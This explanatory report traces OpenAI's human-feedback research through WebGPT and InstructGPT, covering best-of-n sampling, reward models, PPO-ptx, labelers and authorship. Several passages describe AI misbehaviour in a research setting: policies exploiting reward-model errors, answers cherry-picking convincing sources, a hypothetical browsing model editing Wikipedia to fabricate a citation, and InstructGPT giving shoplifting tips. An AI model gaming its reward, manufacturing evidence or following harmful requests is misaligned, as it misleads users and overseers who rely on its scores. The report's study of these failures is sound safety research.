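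Best-of-n worked better than reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter model's best-of-64 answers to single answers from the same imitation-trained model 68% of the time, and the reinforcement learning model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues thought best-of-n might do better simply because it uses more computing when the model answers. The web is also unpredictable, and a model that browses many times can discard the searches that went badly. Finally, most of the reward model's training answers came from imitation and best-of-n models, which may have made its scores harder to exploit with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning.

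Arithmetic supports that last explanation. Picking the best of 64 answers cannot make any answer more than 64 times as likely, so the KL divergence from the original model can be at most the natural logarithm of 64, about 4.2. The 175-billion-parameter reinforcement learning policy had reached a KL divergence of about 12 per question when the researchers stopped training it, so it had more room to exploit the reward model's errors.

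Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n brought little improvement over best-of-n alone. Reinforcement learning also made the policy's answers less varied, which gave best-of-n less to choose from. The researchers therefore left reinforcement learning out of their main models, though the best one still used human feedback and a reward model. They also warned that carefully tuning the imitation model had closed much of the gap they first saw between it and the reinforcement learning model.

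Best-of-n needs care when researchers measure it, because the chosen answer may have won through an error in the reward model. The team therefore trained a second "validation" reward model on different comparisons and used it to score the winners. They also found a way to reuse answers. Suppose a model writes four answers and the first reward model ranks them. There are six possible pairs, and the top answer would win three of them, the second two and the third one. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the validation scores of those answers, the estimated score for best-of-2 is

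(3V₁ + 2V₂ + V₃) / 6

The same counting works for any value of n, so the researchers did not have to draw new answers for each one. The estimates matched human preferences well up to n = 64, but the researchers expected larger values to exploit the validation model too.

On this validation score, doubling the number of demonstrations gained about 0.13 points. Best-of-64's 68% preference rate corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 points, which is as much as nearly six doublings of the demonstrations would have gained if that trend had continued. For the reward model, doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points and doubling the parameters raised it by about 0.4, whereas in 2020 model size had mattered more than data.

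### How the answers compared with people's

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter best-of-64 model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that human feedback was essential, since a model trained only to imitate the demonstrators should not win more than half the time, though they acknowledged that it might if it made fewer random mistakes than the demonstrators did. Their charts show error bars of one standard error without giving the values. The missing values matter most for the 56% result, because a 6-point lead over an even split is convincing only if the standard error is about 3 points or less.

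The same model's answers beat the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test the researchers removed the references and hired new contractors, who got much shorter instructions and had to check facts with a search engine. The previous best system, by Krishna and colleagues, had won 23% of the time but used far less computing. The researchers trusted their Reddit result less than the one against demonstrators. Many ELI5 questions receive only a few quick replies, people there want original explanations rather than ones already on the web, and WebGPT's style differed enough from Reddit's to make the comparison less blind.

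### Misconceptions and leading questions

The team also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that Hilton had helped to write. Some people answer these questions wrongly because of common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. Both figures were higher than GPT-3's but lower than people's. Informativeness matters because a model can score well on truth by refusing to answer. With one standard prompt, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions.

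When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered with one prompt that you would have seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself. Larger WebGPT models gave more answers that were both true and informative than smaller ones did, but larger GPT-3 models did not.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers had people grade WebGPT's answers but used an automated metric for GPT-3's. They also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens, which left about 3% of them empty, and these counted as truthful. The test also doesn't separate the effect of browsing from that of human feedback. In a trivia test, browsing with imitation training alone raised accuracy from 58.7% to 69.5%, so web search probably accounts for a good part of the improvement.

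WebGPT sometimes quoted very unreliable sources. When asked whether you will succeed at something if you dream of it and make a wish, it answered that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". The researchers suspected that training on ELI5 questions had not prepared it for questions designed to mislead.

It also tended to accept a question's assumptions. For each of 10 conspiracy theories and 10 misconceptions, the researchers wrote a sceptical question, a neutral question and one that assumed the false belief, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?". Questions that assumed the belief seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, though 60 questions were too few to be sure. All the models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and a question's slant had no clear effect on this pattern. In another test, the imitation-trained model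 answered "What does a wedding look like?" 64 times, and only 4 answers focused on a named culture other than American.

### Cherry-picked sources and the case for debate

Training on supported claims rewards a model for finding sources that labelers will find convincing, even if the sources do not represent the evidence fairly. OpenAI reported early signs of this in its announcement and concluded that citations would eventually not be enough. A one-sided answer could pass every check, because a quotation would support each of its claims. References may also make users trust an answer more than they should.

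Nakano and colleagues suggested debate as a remedy, in which models would be trained to find evidence for and against a claim. They described this as a simple case of recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* later listed the browsing model and the book summarizer as examples of AI that helps people judge AI.

Hilton explained the wider purpose in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022), which uses AGI to mean artificial general intelligence. He wanted language models that rarely state "negligent falsehoods", meaning claims that are too likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known better. He considered these a clear alignment failure because the model could avoid them but does not. They also relate to the longer-term worry that advanced AI will deceive people. His goal was an assistant whose unhedged claims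 in ordinary use were free of negligent falsehoods 99.9% of the time, and he thought WebGPT's methods could achieve this with better base models, some form of debate, and training on adversarial questions.

One of WebGPT's leaders took seriously the objection that work like this resembles ordinary efforts to make AI more capable, which could attract investment and which others might do anyway. He replied that a project aimed purely at capability would have focused much less on human feedback. This is his own judgement of a project he helped lead, and other laboratories were already connecting language models to search.

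### Letting a model use the live web

WebGPT had access to the real web both during and after training. Nakano and colleagues warned that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. If the model happened to try this, reinforcement learning would probably reinforce it, even though no human demonstrator had ever done it. WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links, and the researchers judged the risk very low at its level of ability. They argued that developers of more capable models should meet a higher standard of proof before giving them web access, and suggested tripwire tests to catch harmful behaviour early.

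Some people worried that the project would encourage others to let AI systems act in the outside world. Hilton thought the case for this concern was weak. He argued that more capable systems need less access to do harm, so only very tight restrictions would add much safety, and those would hinder research. He preferred to discover risky behaviour while the stakes were low. But he wanted researchers to think carefully before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects.

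## How did InstructGPT train a general assistant?

OpenAI's summarizers and WebGPT each performed one task. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used the same method to make GPT-3 carry out almost any written request, such as planning a story, rewriting a paragraph or explaining a piece of code. OpenAI first released the paper on 27 January 2022, according to AIwire (2022), and a preprint followed in March.

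### Why GPT-3 needed coaxing

GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. This was a plausible continuation because a web page with one writing exercise may well contain several. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who led the project with Ryan Lowe, gave the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might start on gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT answered in one sentence that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

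Users could get better results by writing a prompt that made the output they wanted the most likely continuation. Long Ouyang, the paper's first author, gave an example in Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an interview with him and Lowe. To get a summary, a user would paste in a few articles, each followed by its summary, then add the new article and "tldr". Researchers call this few-shot prompting. In a talk that Andresen (2022) wrote up in *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, Ouyang said that making GPT-3 reliable enough for a commercial product could take a surprising amount of work, and that sometimes no amount was enough.

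Lowe told Arize that Christiano, who managed the alignment team at the time, wrote the original proposal. Ouyang has given two slightly different accounts of when the idea arose. In one, a team member suggested it when OpenAI was about to launch its API, which let other companies' software use GPT-3. In the other, it came immediately after the launch. In both, the team had already tried its method on narrower tasks, which fits the dates of the 2019 and 2020 papers.

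### Where the instructions came from

The team needed instructions to train on, but GPT-3's customers seldom wrote any, so labelers wrote the first prompts. Some prompts asked for any task the labeler could think of. Others combined an instruction with several worked examples, such as tweets labeled "positive" or "negative". The rest were based on uses that companies had described when they applied for access to GPT-3.

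The team used these prompts to train a first version of InstructGPT by supervised fine-tuning alone, and customers began testing it in early 2021. Most of the later prompts came from these customers' requests. The researchers used only requests typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified users that it might train on what they wrote. They took at most about 200 prompts from any one customer and removed personal information from the training prompts. They tested the models on requests from customers whose prompts they had not trained on.

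| Training stage | What labelers supplied | Training prompts | Written by labelers | From customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | An example answer | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | A ranking of four to nine answers | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| PPO | Nothing | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

Nearly 46% of the reward model's prompts were requests for new text, such as an advertisement or a story. Open questions made up 12%, brainstorming 11% and chat 8%. About 96% of the data was in English.

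The example answers were less varied than one would expect from their number. When a labeler wrote an instruction with several worked examples, the researchers made several training items from it by showing the model different examples each time. Answers to labelers' own prompts were also short, averaging 38 tokens, compared with 88 for customers' prompts. Most of the supervised data therefore taught GPT-3 to give brief answers to tasks labelers had made up.

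### Choosing and instructing the labelers

The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Customers' requests could be sexual, violent or political, so the researchers looked for people who noticed sensitive content and handled it well. Candidates marked which texts were sensitive, ranked several answers to the same prompt, and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time on the first two tasks and whose replies they graded 6 out of 7 on average. The law did not allow the researchers to hire by demographic group, so they also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they could judge.

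Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree.

The labelers agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group, which did not take the screening test or produce training data, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Labelers evidently did not need screening to agree with one another, though it may still have helped them recognize harmful text.

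The researchers asked labelers to put helpfulness to the user first during training. In the final evaluations, they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The team had not yet decided when a model should refuse a request, so it left that problem for later work.

### Turning rankings into a reward model

A choice between two answers gives one comparison, while a ranking of n answers gives n(n − 1)/2, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 prompts therefore produced at least 199,000 comparisons before the researchers dropped ties, about three times as many as in the 2020 summarization work.

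These comparisons overlap, however. In a set of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs. When the team mixed all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after seeing the data once, because it had trained on each answer up to eight times. The researchers solved this by processing all of a prompt's pairs together and averaging the loss:

loss = average over all pairs of log(1 + exp(−(r_better − r_worse)))

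Here r_better and r_worse are the scores of the answers that the labeler ranked higher and lower. Suppose the reward model gives four answers scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. If the labeler ranked them in the same order, the average loss is 0.21. If the labeler put the second answer ahead of the first, the average loss rises to 0.37. Training on all the answers to a prompt together is also faster, since the network scores nine answers once each instead of repeating the work for 36 pairs.

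InstructGPT used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of every size. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could fit the comparisons better, but its training was less stable and PPO would have needed much more compute. The smaller model predicted the choices of labelers in its training data 72.4 ± 0.4% of the time, about as often as two labelers agreed. Its accuracy fell only to 69.6 ± 0.9% for labelers whose data it had not seen.

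### PPO, and the skills it damaged

OpenAI then trained the policy with PPO on 256,000 responses, so it saw each prompt about eight times. The KL penalty was weaker than in the earlier projects, with β = 0.02. If the policy is 148 times as likely as its starting model to write a response, it loses ln(148) × 0.02 ≈ 0.1 points, compared with 0.5 points at the strength used for news summaries in 2019. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty or with β = 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

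PPO made the model worse at several standard language tests. The researchers called this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with making a model do what people want. They worried, as Christiano had in 2017, that a large loss would tempt developers to skimp on alignment.

Their remedy, PPO-ptx, mixes ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning. The policy tries to maximize

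average of [r − β log(π/ρ)] + γ × average of log π(x)

The first part is the reward with its KL penalty, as in the 2019 formula. The second part is the log probability that the policy gives to x, a passage from GPT-3's original training text. The constant γ, which the team set to 27.8, determines how much the second part counts. Each update pushes the model to write answers that labelers would like and to predict ordinary text well. The team used eight passages for every response, which doubled the training time. In the paper, "InstructGPT" refers to the PPO-ptx models unless otherwise specified.

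These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning with facts in a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible next sentence) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

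PPO-ptx recovered much of the loss on SQuAD and translation, and it beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It hardly helped on DROP, where supervised fine-tuning alone had already lowered the score almost as far as PPO did, so reinforcement learning did not cause all of the loss. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the gaps with GPT-3 were much smaller. PPO-ptx matched GPT-3 on SQuAD and scored 33.3 on DROP against GPT-3's 35.3.

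The researchers also tried a seemingly simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, using GPT-3 itself as the reference. Even a penalty 100 times the usual strength did not restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP, and it greatly reduced the reward.

The InstructGPT paper reports that PPO-ptx still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. The table does not fully support OpenAI's claim in its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), that it did not have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities, as measured by academic tests.

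### How often labelers preferred InstructGPT

Labelers preferred answers from InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion. The researchers ranked models by how often labelers preferred each one's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, and they did not give a head-to-head percentage for InstructGPT against GPT-3. They trained the small InstructGPT model with a larger reward model, which had 6 billion parameters.

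The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT won these comparisons. The error bars are 95% confidence intervals.

| InstructGPT compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

To make the few-shot baseline a strong one, Lowe and Diogo Almeida, another of the paper's main authors, competed to find the text that best got GPT-3 to follow instructions, as scored by the reward model. Each spent an hour searching. Almeida won, and the team put his text in front of every prompt.

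The test prompts favoured InstructGPT because people had written them for an earlier version of it, so the researchers repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results hardly changed, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. The unscreened labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the labelers who had produced the training data. The model had therefore not just learned the habits of 40 people, but the second group came from the same hiring companies and probably resembled the first.

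Labelers also marked specific faults. InstructGPT followed explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 and attempted the wrong task less often. On tasks that should use only the information in the prompt, such as summarizing an article, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

### What supervised fine-tuning achieved without RLHF

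Supervised fine-tuning alone improved on GPT-3. From worst to best, Ouyang and colleagues ranked plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a good prompt, the supervised model and the PPO models. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the supervised model is the best single measure of what the RLHF stage added.

The Bradley–Terry rule gives a rough estimate of how much each training stage contributed. InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of about 1.7 points, and its 73.4% win rate over the supervised model to a lead of about 1.0. Supervised fine-tuning would then account for about 0.7 points of the gain and RLHF for about 1.0. But the labelers' choices do not fit one scale very well. The supervised model beat the FLAN model about 70% of the time, so by the same arithmetic InstructGPT should have beaten the FLAN model 87% of the time. The measured rate was 78%. The arithmetic also puts the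 supervised model roughly level with prompted GPT-3, though the paper ranks the supervised model higher. RLHF probably contributed at least as much as the demonstrations, but the exact split is uncertain.

The PPO policies and the supervised model they beat also differed in more than their training algorithm. The supervised model went through the demonstrations 16 times, while the PPO policies started from a different model that went through them twice, with some ordinary text mixed in. This probably had little effect, since the researchers found that PPO's results were not sensitive to the choice of starting model. The larger difference is that the RLHF stage used rankings for 33,207 prompts in addition to the demonstrations. The team did not test what would have happened if labelers had spent the same time writing more demonstrations, and neither did the 2020 summarization study.

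Ouyang told Arize that the reward model was the critical part of the method. Demonstrations were useful for getting started, he said, but not strictly necessary, because a good few-shot prompt could sometimes replace them. Lowe said that if a model writes terrible summaries, ranking them against each other teaches it little, so it should first imitate some good ones. Demonstrations can change a model's behaviour drastically, and rankings then refine it. He said it was still an open question when to switch from one to the other.

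These accounts mostly match the paper. However, the rankings depended on the earlier stage, because most of the answers that labelers ranked came from supervised models. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists later methods that need no separate reward model, including Direct Preference Optimization and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. Direct Preference Optimization builds the Bradley–Terry rule into the policy's loss, while Kahneman–Tversky Optimization needs only labels marking outputs as desirable or undesirable.

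### Why FLAN and T0 did worse

Other researchers had been teaching language models to follow instructions without collecting preferences, by adding written instructions to examples from public data sets for tasks such as translation and answering questions. FLAN and T0 are two large collections of this kind. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, and used their reward model to choose the best version from each training run.

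The FLAN and T0 models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt. Against OpenAI's supervised model, which was trained on fewer than 13,000 examples, the FLAN model won 29.8 ± 2% of the time and the T0 model 26.8 ± 2%.

The researchers suggested two reasons. Public data sets favour tasks that a program can mark, especially classification and questions with a known answer, but these made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while generating text and brainstorming made up about 57%. The data sets also lacked the variety of real requests. The test favoured OpenAI's model because its training data and the test prompts came from the same kind of customer. The result shows that FLAN and T0 were poor preparation for those customers' requests, but they may still be useful for other purposes.

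### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

In the paper's introduction, the researchers claim that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. When people judged the answers, the researchers described the improvement as "small but significant". Automatic scoring showed a much larger gain. With a standard prompt, it rated 25% of GPT-3's answers as truthful and informative, compared with 27% for the supervised model and 69% for InstructGPT. The acknowledgements thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. The conference version, by Ouyang and colleagues, says only that InstructGPT gave such answers "more often". The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

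OpenAI tested toxicity by having the models complete sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, some of them offensive. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a polite and respectful completion, and about the same number without that request. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. On an automatic toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the 175-billion-parameter version averaged 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3 and 0.26 for the supervised model. RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, which reduced toxicity only when the user asked for that.

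InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. One test, Winogender, compares pairs such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that he had completed the repair" and the same sentence with "she". The researchers used entropy to measure how evenly a model divided its probability between the two sentences. A 50:50 split scores 1 bit, and a 90:10 split about 0.47. GPT-3 and InstructGPT both scored about 0.74 with no instruction. When the prompt asked for respectful and unbiased text, GPT-3 scored 0.80 and InstructGPT 0.70, so the instruction made InstructGPT's choices less even. A weakness of this measure is that it counts any confident choice as bias, including one that goes against a stereotype, and the researchers noticed that the instructed models were simply more certain of their answers.

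### What it cost

Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing, and PPO-ptx took 60. One petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day at a thousand trillion calculations per second. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the two stages together used less than 2% as much. These figures exclude the reward model, the experiments and the labelers' wages, but the researchers wrote that the total cost was a fraction of GPT-3's.

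InstructGPT's developers concluded that, at that time, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for their customers' requests. Andresen drew the same lesson in an article for Scale AI, which had supplied some of the labelers and so had a commercial interest in that conclusion. Andresen also wrote that the 1.3-billion-parameter model needs less than a hundredth of GPT-3's compute, but the hundredfold difference in the paper is in the number of parameters.

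### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues named four groups of people who shaped GPT-3's behaviour, and did not claim to have trained it on human values in general.

- The labelers wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia.
- The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room.
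- OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts. A customer might want an app that keeps people using it as long as possible, which may not be what those people want.
- For most of the project, OpenAI chose those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. This tilted the group towards the company's own networks, so it did not represent everyone whom language models would affect.

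The labelers also had to guess what a customer meant, because they saw only the prompt and not how the customer would use the answer. They marked the intention as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts. Early in the project, they judged whether each answer was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how the text would be used.

Usually only one person ranked the answers to each prompt, to save money, so the reward model could not distinguish disagreement between people from a single labeler's mistake. The researchers doubted that the average preference was always the right target. They suggested giving more weight to labelers from a minority group when the text particularly affects that group. They also considered letting different groups use models trained on their own preferences, though such models could still affect everyone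 else.

Lowe repeated much of this to Arize. He wanted to move beyond "aligning to the average labeler", and said that OpenAI did not want to be the "moral dictator" that decides which values are correct.

### What it still got wrong

InstructGPT often accepted false assumptions. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories and attributed some to experts. The team suspected the training data contained too few questions of this kind. InstructGPT also avoided simple answers. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it said nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers thought this was partly because they had told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, which taught the reward model to favour hedging.

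InstructGPT also struggled with requests that had several constraints, such as one for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. In one published sample, it was asked to make a shopping list from a recipe. It began with a baking instruction and then listed quantities that the recipe did not give, including eight zucchini and a pound of beef.

InstructGPT did better than expected on some requests that were rare in its training data. It answered questions about computer code and followed some instructions in other languages, though when asked in Swedish for a story about a frog, it wrote the story in English. According to Andresen, none of the labelers were programmers. Ouyang suspected that the variety of customers' requests explained this ability, but he was not sure. The researchers did not measure this ability systematically, and they chose example prompts that illustrated it.

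"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes InstructGPT's tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model suggested several methods. This behavior resulted from OpenAI's decision to put helpfulness first during training.

Ouyang and Lowe also expected problems that better instructions to labelers would not solve. Ouyang said a contractor might need a long time to judge a review of computer code, or might not be able to judge it at all. Lowe pointed out that training on rankings optimizes for "outputs that sound good to humans". He did not think models were yet finding deceptive ways to earn high scores, but he wanted researchers to watch for it.

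## Who led the work at OpenAI, and why did they call it alignment?

Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike led InstructGPT, but other people had started the research behind it. The leadership of OpenAI's work on human feedback changed several times between 2017 and 2022. Christiano described these changes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, two years after he left the company, and the papers' authorship notes support most of his account.

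### From Amodei to Leike

Amodei was Christiano's manager when Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. Irving joined in the middle of that year, and in 2018 he started the larger team that applied the method to language models. He later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Christiano gives no date for this, but two papers suggest it happened between September 2019 and September 2020. In the first, Ziegler and colleagues listed Irving with an OpenAI address. In the second, Stiennon and colleagues named Christiano as the leader of the Reflection team and thanked Irving for guidance on "earlier iterations of the project".

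Under Christiano, the team improved its summarization work until it seemed ready for use in a product. Some members then began working on the product, and Lowe, who had co-written the summarization paper, ended up leading them. The team also started on tasks that people can judge only with help from AI systems, such as summarizing books. At the start of 2021 Christiano left to return to theoretical research, and Leike took over. Leike had worked on the 2017 experiments and recursive reward modeling at DeepMind.

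Christiano recalled that Lowe's group became a separate team. Ouyang and colleagues instead describe InstructGPT as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team, with Lowe and Leike as "the team leads". Both accounts can be true if the Alignment team contained two smaller teams, but nobody involved says so explicitly.

Schulman and three colleagues led WebGPT, which is not part of this succession. Christiano commented on drafts, and Leike and Lowe appear in the acknowledgements for helpful discussions.

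### Who worked on more than one paper

Forty-two people co-wrote at least one of the five main papers, which cover the 2017 experiments, the 2019 work on GPT-2, the 2020 summarization project, WebGPT and InstructGPT. Thirteen of them co-wrote two or more.

| Author | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | WebGPT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Jeff Wu | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
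| Dario Amodei | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| Long Ouyang | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Tom Brown | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Jan Leike | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ |
| Alec Radford | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| Nisan Stiennon | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| Daniel Ziegler | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| Ryan Lowe | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Jacob Hilton | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Xu Jiang | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| John Schulman | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |

No one is credited on all five papers. Only Christiano and Leike are credited on both the 2017 paper and InstructGPT, and only Wu is on all four language-model papers. The strongest link is between the 2020 summarization paper and InstructGPT. InstructGPT lists nine primary authors, four of whom (Ouyang, Wu, Lowe and Christiano) had worked on the summarization paper. Christiano had left OpenAI about a year before InstructGPT came out.

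The table gives the same tick to a team leader as to someone who helped for a few weeks, and it leaves some people out. Irving ran the language team but is an author of only one of these papers. Beth Barnes is an author of none, although she helped to hire labelers in 2020 and suggested WebGPT. Amodei's ticks stop after 2020 because he left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic.

### Radford, Schulman and the GPT-3 team

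Radford, one of the best-known names in the table, came to human feedback as an expert on language models. He was the first author of the first GPT paper in 2018 and the GPT-2 paper in 2019. In 2017, he and two colleagues found that a model trained only to predict the text of product reviews could classify sentiment after very few labeled examples. Ziegler and colleagues cited this result as a possible reason 5,000 comparisons were enough to change GPT-2's style. Radford helped build the 2017 prototype and was an author of the next two papers, but he appears only in the acknowledgements of the InstructGPT paper.

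Schulman's field was reinforcement learning algorithms. He was the first author of the papers on TRPO, which trained the simulated robots in 2017, and PPO, which trained the language models. In his Talk RL interview, he connected WebGPT with OpenAI's earlier attempt to build agents that use websites. In August 2022, however, he, Leike and Wu wrote OpenAI's statement of its approach to alignment research, so by then he was publicly committed to that aim, whatever first drew him to the work.

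Many of the same people worked on human feedback and built larger language models. Five of the 2019 paper's eight authors (Brown, Radford, Wu, Ziegler and Amodei) are also on the GPT-3 paper, with Brown as first author and Amodei as last. Wu and Amodei had worked on GPT-2 as well. OpenAI's safety researchers and the people scaling up its models were therefore not two separate groups.

The safety researchers also had a reason to want better language models, since their 2018 proposals for supervising very capable AI needed systems that could work in ordinary language. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues wrote that language models were "unlikely to be ready for these tasks in their full generality". This was a safety motive for building larger models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI built them for that reason. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says that his colleagues' fine-tuning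 work took place in parallel with GPT-2, but he does not say that anyone made GPT-2 for the sake of human feedback.

### How each paper explained its purpose

The five papers justify the work in different ways. Christiano and colleagues began with a practical reason. Reinforcement learning had recently succeeded on tasks with a well-specified reward, they wrote, and overcoming that restriction would greatly expand its possible impact. They then said that the difficulty of specifying a reward also lay behind recent concerns about misalignment, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people. They argued that enabling people to tell agents what they really wanted would be "a significant step" towards addressing these concerns. Their abstract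 does not mention safety or misalignment.

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues wrote that applying the method to language was important "both from a capability and safety perspective", and they began with capability. A model trained only on examples of good text has no way to correct the mistakes it makes when writing its own, and earlier researchers had found that training against automatic scores such as ROUGE can make summaries worse. Conversation was a particularly strong case because nobody can define its goal without the person taking part, and because a supervised model is more likely to reach situations unlike its training data the longer the conversation lasts. On safety, they noted that amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling need language.

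Stiennon and colleagues stated a safety motive more explicitly in the 2020 paper. They wrote in the introduction that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI had motivated their methods "in part". In the section on broader impacts, they wrote that their main motive was to align algorithms with their designers' preferences. They began with the current problem that many systems optimize a rough measure of what their designers want, as when YouTube's recommendations promote click-bait. In the long term, they expected the mistakes of more capable systems to be harder to spot and to do more damage. An inaccurate summary is easy to check and does little harm, while a car that imitates human drivers might be substantially less safe than one trained to drive as people would prefer.

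They also listed ways the method could do harm and saw few obvious solutions. Someone could use human feedback to make a model more persuasive, to make people dependent on it, or to produce large amounts of toxic text.

Nakano and colleagues introduced WebGPT as work on answering questions, because question-answering systems might become one of the main ways people learn about the world. In discussing why AI systems should make fewer false statements, they distinguished falsehoods that the training objective encourages, such as common misconceptions in web text, from those that occur because a model fails at its objective, such as plausible invented facts. More data and computing should reduce the second kind, but a model that predicts text perfectly will still repeat the misconceptions in it. Repeating them is an alignment problem in the sense used in this line of work, because the objective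 itself is wrong.

Ouyang and colleagues bring up alignment in the abstract of the InstructGPT paper. They write that making language models bigger does not in itself make them better at following a user's intent, and that because such models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, they "are not aligned with their users". They give longer-term reasons in the discussion, where they write that alignment failures could have more severe consequences as models grow and people use them where safety is critical.

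The 2017 paper, WebGPT and InstructGPT cite Bostrom's book, but the 2019 and 2020 papers don't, so the citations don't support a steady move from worries about superintelligence to customer service. Some of the variation probably reflects each paper's intended readers. Researchers who want a machine learning conference to accept their paper have good reason to begin with a problem that reviewers already recognize, so the order of the arguments is weak evidence of which one mattered most to them.

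In 2017, "misalignment" described a gap between people's values and the objectives of reinforcement learning systems. By 2020, Stiennon and colleagues were also using it for the gap between imitating human-written text and producing good text, and they called summarizers that make up facts "misaligned". The word therefore had this everyday meaning before OpenAI had a product that used the method.

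### Aligned with what?

Ouyang and colleagues took their definition of alignment from Leike's 2018 proposal on reward modeling, in which an aligned system acts according to the user's intentions. They counted both explicit intentions, such as the instruction itself, and implicit ones, such as not wanting to be lied to. They also borrowed the terms "helpful, honest and harmless" from a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, who wanted language models to have these qualities.

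These aims can conflict. When a prompt asked for offensive text, for example, InstructGPT supplied it more readily than GPT-3. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" acknowledges that models that follow users' intentions better are also easier to misuse, and says that alignment techniques are "not a panacea" for the safety problems of language models.

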